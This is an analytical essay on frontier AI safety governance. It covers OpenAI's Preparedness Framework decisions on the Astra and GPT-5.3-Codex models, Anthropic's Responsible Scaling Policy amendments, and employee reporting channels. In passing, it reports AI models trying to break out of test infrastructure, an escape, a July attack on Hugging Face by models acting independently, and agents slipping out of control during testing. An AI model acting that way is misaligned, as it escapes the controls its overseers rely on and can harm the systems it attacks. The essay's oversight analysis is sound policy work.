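Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to which OpenAI had to apply its rule on halting development until the company has specified a Critical standard. Many developers have made similar promises, and METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of their policies.

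It is hard to say when the rule took effect. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, but it had been unable to rule out that designation since early August. The halt should have begun on 7 August under the reasoning OpenAI had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Instead, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls.

This can reasonably be defended, because the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified a standard, and OpenAI published a list of stricter controls along with its finding. These controls included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone stealing the model would need) and universal monitoring of Astra when it acted as an agent. If they amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI could continue any work that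 complied with them. The framework does not specify where the company must publish the standard or how detailed it must be.

But the controls were still changing. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, and that a significant number of workloads remained paused until they met those requirements. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. The closest thing to a public standard is a passage headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", which OpenAI did not publish until 1 September. According to this passage, safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on such targets. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes on its own, both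 during development and after release.

The passage doesn't give a failure rate for "robustly" or a time limit for "rapidly", but OpenAI did report test results. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, tempted models to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the forbidden requests, so blocking those depended on the other safeguards. The post doesn't specify what score would have been too low for release, and OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient while a new round of adversarial testing was still under way.

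OpenAI also had not amended the framework, although it had expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level. The September post used the April 2025 definition of Critical and mentioned no amendment. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. The halt rule is a firmer commitment, and OpenAI's response to it is best described as turning a halt into a partial pause and writing the standard as it went along. That may have been safe, but a compliance officer relying only on the framework could not have established that the work was allowed to continue.

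The halt rule appears only in the voluntary framework. In its document for regulators, OpenAI defines the highest tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but does not require an automatic halt. The company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and it may continue to develop one whose remaining risk it accepts. Under that document, the important question about Astra is whether the safeguards were good enough, not whether work should have stopped in the meantime, which matters only under the voluntary framework.

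OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Two days earlier, it had declined to give a specific date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else received a version with safeguards that might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. These restrictions match one of the SAG's formal options, recommending different conditions of release, but OpenAI did not mention the SAG in its three posts about Astra in August and on 1 September.

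### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. When OpenAI cleared the first Astra for release, it had cited the model's ability to stay within scope as an improvement over earlier models. The company therefore appears to have applied the same criterion to both models and reached different decisions, as one would hope a working review would do.

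The decision also had a commercial cost, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch, but the cost was probably smaller than it would have been for the first Astra because customers already had a strong model to use. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the escape on 20 September, which gave it reasons to be careful that had little to do with the strength of its review committee.

OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and said that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, for example from research to internal use. Decisions at these points "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. Appendix B, however, makes reviewing each covered deployment part of the SAG's job. The two texts are compatible if the SAG's review is optional at earlier stages and compulsory before release. In that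 case, staff could stop a model at an earlier stage without the SAG considering it, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra does not necessarily show the SAG's influence.

### What outsiders can infer about the reviewers

Outsiders can see what leadership decided about a release, but seldom what the reviewers advised. The SAG may have recommended exactly the restrictions that Astra launched with, asked for a longer delay and been overruled, or been content with fewer restrictions. The public record is consistent with all three. A cancelled release is also ambiguous, since leadership may have wanted to cancel it anyway. Outsiders can judge a review body's power only from cases where it disagreed with the decision makers, and companies have little reason to publish those disagreements.

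The number of launches a committee refuses doesn't show how much influence it has. Suppose it reviews twenty launches in a year and approves every one. It may be doing its job well, because product teams expected objections and fixed their problems early. Or its members may have learned to recommend only what leadership will accept. To tell which, one has to compare the first proposal for each launch with what the company released, and find out who asked for the changes. Added tests, replaced safeguards and postponed dates are evidence of influence if the reviewers requested them.

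OpenAI's employees can check whether a release followed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation more easily than anyone outside. They can request a summary of the recommendation and of the model's test results, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. The framework lists this right under internal transparency. If employees use it, it may be one of the more useful checks on the chief executive's power to overrule the group.

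Outside assessors may eventually see more. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. If an employee told Apollo that leadership had overruled the SAG, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

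A court could go further. If the California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI proceeds, the state's lawyers can ask for internal records of who warned whom, and when. According to the complaint, OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The allegations concern testing more than release. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

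### Signs that a review has lost its force

Safety advice that arrives after the company has fixed the launch date is a bad sign. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days for work that had once taken months.

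Testing can be shortened without getting worse. In the framework it published that same month, OpenAI argued that more frequent launches require automated evaluations, with periodic deeper studies to validate them. An automated test can do in hours what took experts weeks. The length of testing matters less than whether a bad result could still have changed the release date. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which counts in its favour. An auditor can check other launches by comparing the date of the reviewers' recommendation with the date the company first promised the model to customers.

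It is also a bad sign when reviewers report to the head of the product they are reviewing. Someone whose pay and promotion depend on a successful launch will find it harder to recommend a delay, however honest they are. OpenAI's framework does not bar product leaders from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A separate reporting line helps, but in most companies both lines lead to the same chief executive, who answers for revenue as well as safety. It therefore also helps to know who can remove a reviewer before their term ends, and what happened to the last person who recommended against a launch.

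The third sign is a review file with no refusals in it. Sometimes this only means that people settled their objections in conversation before anyone wrote them down. A company can get objections on record by having reviewers submit a dated recommendation before they meet the executive who will decide, and by having the executive explain in writing any departure from it. If several years of such records contain no refusals, requests for further tests or postponed launches, the reviewers have probably been approving decisions that other people had already made.

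## Settling unclear wording and changing the text

Reviewers sometimes find that a framework does not clearly fit the model they are assessing. The company can then interpret the existing text by deciding what it requires in this case, or amend it by publishing new wording that applies from a stated date.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) interprets its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), while the board approves amendments and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) first. OpenAI divides the work less clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI doesn't say who interprets the rest of the framework, such as which safeguards a covered model needs, so those questions presumably go to leadership, which makes every other final decision. The SAG also reviews proposed amendments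 and makes recommendations to leadership, which decides whether to adopt them, as it does with releases.

At both companies, interpreting a rule is easier than amending it. An amendment produces a new version that anyone can compare with the old one, while an interpretation may leave no public record. A company that wants to relax a rule without much argument therefore has a reason to call the change an interpretation. It may also sincerely believe that the rule never meant what its critics think.

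### The wording behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI faced this problem in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because its tests could not rule out that rating. For each threshold, a table in the framework describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For a High cyber model, the safeguards include protection against misuse by customers and, for "large-scale internal deployment", protection against misalignment.

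The second requirement exists because a model that is good at hacking might break out of the systems meant to contain it. According to the risk column, this danger arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. The dispute was over whether the condition in the risk column also limits the requirement in the safeguard column.

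| Place in the framework | Wording | Does it mention autonomy as a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | Yes, but for the danger |
| High cyber, safeguard column | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | No |
| Research categories, row on long-range autonomy | For models High or Critical in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | Only through the name of the row |

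The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, read the safeguard column literally. On its reading, OpenAI had to put the misalignment safeguards in place because GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have done so, and claimed that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

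OpenAI had given its own reading in a note in the model's system card. The company said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed these safeguards when used internally. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

### Which reading fits the text

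OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose. If a model cannot work alone long enough to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, safeguards against that danger may add work without adding much safety. The safeguard column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", also suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it.

But the safeguard column sets its own conditions, requiring misuse safeguards "for external deployment" and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The drafters knew how to limit a requirement, and they did not limit the misalignment requirement to autonomous models. Readers had also understood it that way before the dispute. ailabwatch's 2025 critique of the new framework described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

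The framework's appendix is stronger evidence against OpenAI. It lists claims a company can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. The first is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. A company can therefore satisfy the requirement by showing that its model lacks autonomy, which would make little sense if the requirement applied only to models already found to be autonomous. On this reading, OpenAI could have relied on its model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to prove it in a Safeguards Report and let the SAG judge the proof.

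The row on research categories is weaker evidence than it first appears. Taken literally, it would require a misalignment report for any model that is High in any category. OpenAI had been treating models as High in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, so several earlier models would have needed reports too. Another row in the same table refers to "the discovered capability", which suggests that these responses apply only once OpenAI has found the capability. That reading helps OpenAI, but the row on research categories still shows what kind of document it expected to produce.

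thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, found the text unambiguous and reported that Steven Adler, who had also investigated, was unconvinced by OpenAI's explanations. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the same about the wording. They overstate the case a little, because the risk column gives OpenAI's reading some support. Still, theirs is the more natural reading, and the appendix makes it considerably stronger.

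### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Under OpenAI's reading of the framework, it still had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" that capability, based on proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including the SAG. The SAG therefore seems to have ruled on a factual question. OpenAI did not say whether the SAG or someone else had decided what the framework meant.

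OpenAI concedes in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the benchmark's second version, up from 64% for the model's predecessor, according to thezvi. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether that score is reassuring. The Midas Project argued that even OpenAI's previous model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

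Other evidence in the card is mixed. After the simulated network attacks, OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through long operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, saw it make meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. Two other findings support OpenAI's position. The model had solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and internal monitoring suggested that it had little tendency towards misalignment. The monitoring result is useful, but it concerns the model's inclinations rather than its ability to act autonomously.

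The two definitions also overlap awkwardly. One way for a model to be High in cybersecurity is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack carried out without human direction. The company said it could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, yet concluded that it lacked long-range autonomy. Autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack requires it, but a model that can automate whole attacks has most of the abilities in that definition.

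thezvi argued that OpenAI should have used the same default for both, and treated the model as autonomous until it could show otherwise. That is hard to answer. OpenAI's reading of the text is defensible, but it had much weaker grounds for saying that the model fell outside the rule even on that reading.

### Whether OpenAI should have clarified the rule first

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the launch. This argument does not depend on which reading is right. If the old text required the safeguards, the company needed an amendment to avoid them, and if it didn't, an amendment would have taken little effort and prevented the dispute. OpenAI's amendment procedure does not require a board vote, so the company could probably have made a one-line change quickly.

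One could say in OpenAI's defence that staff may have noticed the problem only while writing the system card, and that disclosing it was better than keeping quiet. The disclosure was candid. In the same section, OpenAI admits that it monitored internal use asynchronously, reviewing actions after the model had taken them, and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Few companies volunteer such information, and critics could not have made their case so precisely without it.

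By explaining the rule's intended meaning in a system card, OpenAI relaxed the rule in practice but left the framework unchanged. A new employee who read only the framework would have thought the stricter rule applied. Amending the framework just before release could also have raised suspicion, but the amendment would have had a date and a new text, and OpenAI would have had to defend changing the rule.

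OpenAI should have settled the wording before large numbers of employees started using GPT-5.3-Codex, because the requirement concerned large-scale internal deployment, not public release. Its Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug the model's training, and OpenAI had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months. Delaying the launch would not have corrected a breach that had already happened inside the company.

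A compliance team that finds an ambiguity this late can follow the stricter reading until someone with authority changes the text. Contract law has a similar rule, under which courts may read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. The stricter reading could have been burdensome for OpenAI, since it did not yet have monitoring that could stop a harmful action in time. It could instead have limited internal use of the model until that monitoring was in place. "Large-scale" is also unclear, but use by a small team presumably would not have counted.

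### What happened to the interpretation

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) applied the same interpretation to another model with High cyber safeguards. OpenAI again said that the danger arises in conjunction with long-range autonomy, and that it did not yet have evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It cited TerminalBench and added a new reason, that similar models such as GPT-5.3-Codex had shown limited coherence and persistence towards goals when OpenAI monitored their internal use. OpenAI no longer mentioned in this section that the wording was ambiguous.

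The new reason is better evidence than a proxy test because it comes from real work. But OpenAI made the observations on similar models. GPT-5.4 Thinking itself solved five of Irregular's eleven multi-stage challenges, with an average success rate of 11%, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular interpreted this as greater capability in long operations. The result weakened the best outside evidence that the model lacked autonomy, but OpenAI's conclusion stayed the same.

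No regulator has publicly settled the question. In February the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. The lawsuit the state filed in November arose from the July attack on Hugging Face.

That attack revived the dispute. The models reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the condition OpenAI had read into its own text. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The attack shows how quickly an exemption based on a missing capability can expire, and why someone has to recheck it for every model. It does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, because it involved two later models.

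The July attack also started an argument about the Critical threshold. One route to a Critical rating requires a model to produce working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston himself said it was unclear whether the exploits in the attack were severe enough. The framework's second route requires a model to attack a well-defended target in a new way when given only a general goal. This route does not mention severity, so Johnston's doubt doesn't settle the rating. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models met the Critical standard.

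OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Nine months after OpenAI promised clearer wording on autonomy, its staff apparently still had to combine the April 2025 framework with a note in a system card.

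### Scope words

Scope words determine whether a rule applies. They attract disputes because a company that successfully argues a rule doesn't apply never has to discuss whether its safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told *TechCrunch* that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published the next day covers "every frontier model" the company plans to release, and gives o1 and o3 as examples, but does not define "frontier". OpenAI's head of safety systems later argued that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence. If "frontier" means a company's most capable models, this is a reasonable answer, and a weaker model is less likely to cross a danger threshold. But it is a less convincing reason for publishing no safety report, because many developers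 were about to build GPT-4.1 into their products.

Google's dispute was over the word "experimental". It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro under that label in March 2025 and opened it to all users of its Gemini app within a week, but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. Google said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. The label may have honestly described an unfinished product. But the need for a safety report depends more on how many people can use a model than on how confident the company is in it, and anyone with a Google account could use this one before the card appeared.

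xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a numerical limit and still found a way around it. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. It explained that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher, who writes on behalf of the Midas Project, replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it works as an agent. xAI's exemption would be easier to accept if the framework had listed it beforehand.

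Google was in another such dispute in February 2026, over whether an update was large enough to need new tests. Its framework calls for them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on it. Whichever model it ran on, a score that more than doubles is a material increase in performance on any ordinary reading. The existing evaluations were therefore not enough to satisfy the framework, though the further ones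 may have been.

Companies could avoid much of this by tying scope to facts that staff can check, such as the number of people with access to a model or a specified rise in test scores. But it can be hard to tell why a model meets a fixed limit. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on MASK, just inside the limit. The score alone doesn't show whether the model had become more honest or had been trained towards the test.

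### Narrowing the insider threat

Anthropic changed its security standard openly, but the timing was awkward because it was about to apply the standard for the first time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) then sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, required strong protection against the theft of model weights, and the earlier text included Anthropic's own employees among the potential attackers. Version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning roughly those who had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

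Anthropic presented the change as minor. There is a practical argument for it, because the people who run these systems need access to do their jobs, and stopping a skilled and trusted engineer from stealing something is among the hardest problems in security. Since a standard that nobody can meet is not much use, Anthropic could reasonably have decided that this threat belonged in the next level up.

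Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. He doubted that the change was small, since the public did not know what share of employees could get such access and Anthropic had not explained which systems counted. The exclusion covered a narrow and difficult problem if only a handful of engineers had access, but if half the company could request it, the standard no longer covered much of the insider threat.

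The timing is suggestive but does not prove Greenblatt right. A company is likely to discover which parts of a standard are badly drafted when it first prepares to apply it, so honest corrections tend to come at the same time as convenient ones. Anthropic could have resolved the doubt by stating whether its protections on 22 May would have met the old text. If they would not have, Anthropic narrowed its promise just before it had to keep it; otherwise, the amendment changed little in practice.

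### Dropping the promise to pause alone

Version 3.0 of the RSP, in February 2026, made a much larger change. Under earlier versions, Anthropic's central commitment was to hold back a model if it reached a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did, with one exception. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

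Competitors, which the earlier policy had addressed in a footnote, became central to the new one. *TIME* reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to publish more about its own.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it did not make sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, the most advanced models would come from companies that might take less care, and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. A pause by one company is a weaker safeguard than a pause by all of them.

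Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said that the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could trigger a ruinous slowdown. He worried that the rule made evaluators decide whether a model was dangerous while knowing that one answer would stop the company, though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

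Gallagher accepts that the pressure was real but draws a different lesson. She argues that the requirements were sound but failed because they applied only to Anthropic, and that they should apply to everyone. She recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. That prediction now looks right, although one company's decision does not show that the outcome was unavoidable.

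Karnofsky's argument also applies to the replacement policy. Anthropic's leaders now have to judge whether the company is ahead, and deciding that it is could require a delay, so they will feel some pressure to find that a competitor has caught up. Outsiders may find this easier to check than the old question, since published benchmarks roughly show who is leading, but these benchmarks don't include the best models inside each company. It helps that both the board and the LTBT must approve when Anthropic's case rests largely on a comparison with competitors.

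### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its own competitor clause when it revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also share information showing that its own safeguards remain stronger.

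OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can do less good once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. If criminals can already use a rival's model to attack a power grid, refusing to help them on ChatGPT will protect fewer people. Fortune (2025) put the change more starkly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause has more conditions than Fortune's description suggests, but it mentions Critical models, so such a release is possible.

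Fortune also contrasted the new framework with the old promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. Part of that contrast comes from a change in what OpenAI measures. It used to rate a model with its safeguards in place, but now it rates what the model can do and then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. The same model could be medium under the old system and High under the new one without being any more dangerous to release. The competitor clause does loosen the commitment, because it allows weaker safeguards for the same capability.

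OpenAI's most reassuring condition is that it stay more protective than the other developer, but how much protection this requires depends on who that developer is. If a rival releases a model with no safeguards, almost any safeguard would satisfy it. The main constraint is then the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met. OpenAI says it will stay more protective to avoid a race to the bottom, but a minimum standard that competitors' conduct could not lower would do more to prevent one.

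### How to tell a clarification from a retreat

Five questions help to distinguish a clarification from a retreat from the commitment. When did the company change the text, and was a model about to trigger the old rule? Did the change make the rule stricter or looser? What reason did the company give, and had it given that reason before it needed to justify the change? Who approved the change? Would the company have breached the old text without the change?

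| Question | GPT-5.3-Codex note | RSP version 2.2 | RSP version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | With the first model to trigger the rule | Eight days before the standard applied | Two weeks after Anthropic said a lower research threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
| Direction | Looser | Looser | Looser on pausing, stricter on publishing |
| Stated reason | The intended meaning was always narrower | A minor change of scope | A pause by one company would not help |
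| Approval | SAG confirmed the lack of autonomy; OpenAI did not say who settled the meaning | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Board, after consulting the LTBT |
| Breach of the old text? | Apparently, on the more natural reading | Unknown | None known |

The last question, whether the company would have complied with the old text, matters most. If it would have, the change in wording has little immediate effect, even if it comes at a bad time. If it would not have, the company is now doing something its published rules had forbidden, even if it calls the change a clarification. By this standard, OpenAI's note was probably a retreat. The staff who wrote it may have sincerely remembered a narrower intention, but readers can rely only on what a company published.

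Version 3.0 was a retreat too, but Anthropic announced it as a change and gave its reasons, so people could argue about whether it was wise. A retreat can be the right decision, because companies write these rules years before they know what the models will be like, and some will turn out to be mistaken. Version 2.2 is harder to classify because Anthropic has not disclosed whether it already met the old standard.

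A single clarification that favors the company is weak evidence that staff are changing the rules, but a long series of them is much stronger evidence. If unclear wording is a drafting accident, some clarifications should inconvenience the company. An auditor can check this if staff keep a dated register of each question of interpretation, the readings they considered, the one they chose, who decided, and which models it affected. If, after several years, every entry allows the company to do what it already wanted to do, the staff interpreting the rules have been changing them.

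## Handling employees' reports that a commitment was broken

Outsiders can compare a company's system card with its safety framework, but only employees can see whether staff switched on the monitoring that both documents describe. The company may therefore learn of a breach only if an employee reports it.

Employees can report a broken commitment only if they have enough information to notice it. Since July 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has required the company to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Before that, the company had to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. Those staff are now entitled only to a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable security measure, but fewer people can now check the most sensitive claims against what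 they see at work.

### One report at Anthropic

The RSP commits Anthropic to having a process for noncompliance reports, and a separate policy describes that process. Anthropic released the current version of the policy to staff in February 2026 and published it in March.

Suppose Anthropic's latest Risk Report states that automated monitors review everything AI agents do inside the company. An engineer discovers that one research cluster has had no monitoring for six weeks and that nobody has recorded the gap. Under the RSP, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with the Risk Report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. The engineer isn't sure whether this gap counts as a breach.

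1. She asks informally. Anthropic added this option in February 2026, and using it does not start an investigation.
2. The answer doesn't satisfy her, so she files a formal report, by email or through an anonymous hotline.
3. The Integrity and Compliance team triages the report, which means working out what it concerns, how urgent it is and who should handle it.
4. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or another leader investigates. The RSP requires Anthropic to give staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.
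5. If the investigator upholds the report, Anthropic takes "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Here that might mean restoring the monitoring and searching six weeks of logs. Anthropic documents the report and its findings either way.
6. The board hears about the report in a quarterly update, even if the investigator rejected it. If Anthropic determines that the report is substantiated and involves "a material safety risk", it must notify the board promptly. It may also notify the public, but does not have to.

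### What speaks for this design

There is a good case for letting employees ask informal questions without triggering an investigation. The engineer may be wrong, and a colleague may be able to show her a record of the gap that she hadn't seen. If every question led to interviews and an entry in a board report, people would ask later and less often. The danger is that if a manager tells her six weeks is not "noteworthy" and she drops it, the manager has interpreted the RSP without leaving a record. A compliance team can log such questions and answers without names, and remind everyone who asks that they can still file a formal report.

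Having the RSO investigate also makes some sense, because the RSO knows the policy well and has the authority to get problems fixed. But a serious report will often question something the RSO approved or was supposed to oversee. The RSP has a special rule for reports that concern "the conduct of the RSO", but it is unclear whether a missing monitor would count, so whoever triages the report has to decide. It would be safer to choose an investigator who had no part in the decision in question, whether or not the report names the RSO.

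Anonymity protects people who fear for their jobs, but it makes investigation harder. Suppose an engineer anonymously reports that her company failed to monitor a cluster it had committed to monitor. The investigator needs to know which cluster went unmonitored, when, and how she found out. If only four people can see the relevant records, her answers may identify her. If the hotline lets her and the investigator exchange messages, she can decide how much to reveal with each answer. The investigator can also request records for every cluster instead of only the one she named, so that the request does not point to her.

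Whether a breach counts as "material" determines when the board hears about it. The RSP leaves that judgment to Anthropic as a whole, so in practice it probably falls to the investigator or the RSO. Wrongly judging a breach immaterial can delay the news by up to three months. The quarterly update limits the damage if it describes each case rather than only counting reports. In the engineer's case, nobody can know how serious the gap was until someone has searched the logs, so Anthropic could sensibly treat such a breach as material until the search shows otherwise.

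### Reports about the RSO

The December 2025 version of the policy offered fewer options. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, explains in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that reports went to the RSO (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the RSO's own behaviour. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the policy seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations too. But it applied only to suspected breaches of the RSP, and Anthropic left other misconduct to unpublished policies.

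Version 3.4 of the RSP requires at least one recipient of a report about the RSO's conduct to be a board member. The February policy should match, because Anthropic says it aligned that policy with version 3.0 of the RSP, and its changelog lists no later change to the reporting rule. The December arrangement would meet the requirement because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director, but the requirement is weak if an executive can satisfy it. The president works alongside the RSO, and her brother, the chief executive, approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO. A director who does not work for the company would be more independent.

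### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) divides reports into misconduct, which can lead to a formal investigation, and AI safety concerns, which go through a review. Its first example of a safety concern is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, so a claim that OpenAI broke its framework would be reviewed as a safety concern.

In a safety review, the Compliance team and subject experts assess whether the right people made the decision "based on sufficient information". They may conclude that the report is about "a business or policy decision" that the right people have already made or are making. They may also escalate the report to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

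For many concerns, a discussion among experts will help more than an inquiry into wrongdoing, because employees often disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is strong enough. OpenAI accepts concerns about risks that its framework does not mention, whereas Anthropic's noncompliance policy covers only its Responsible Scaling Policy, though Anthropic has separate channels for emergencies and for suggestions about safety.

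But the review can end without settling whether the company broke its framework, even when that is what the employee reported. Suppose an employee had complained in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. The SAG had considered the model's autonomy and leadership had approved the release, so the reviewers could have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision. They could then have closed the case without deciding what the framework required, even though an informed decision made in good faith can still violate it.

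The conduct described in the same complaint could also qualify as misconduct, which OpenAI defines to include violations of law and "intentional" violations of its AI safety policies. An employee who finds a breach seldom knows whether it was intentional, and even an unintentional breach of OpenAI's compliance framework may violate SB 53. An employee who wants a formal investigation therefore has a reason to allege that the breach was intentional or illegal. It would be better to investigate every specific claim of a breach and consider intent at the end.

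| | Anthropic's RSP process | OpenAI's safety review |
|---|---|---|
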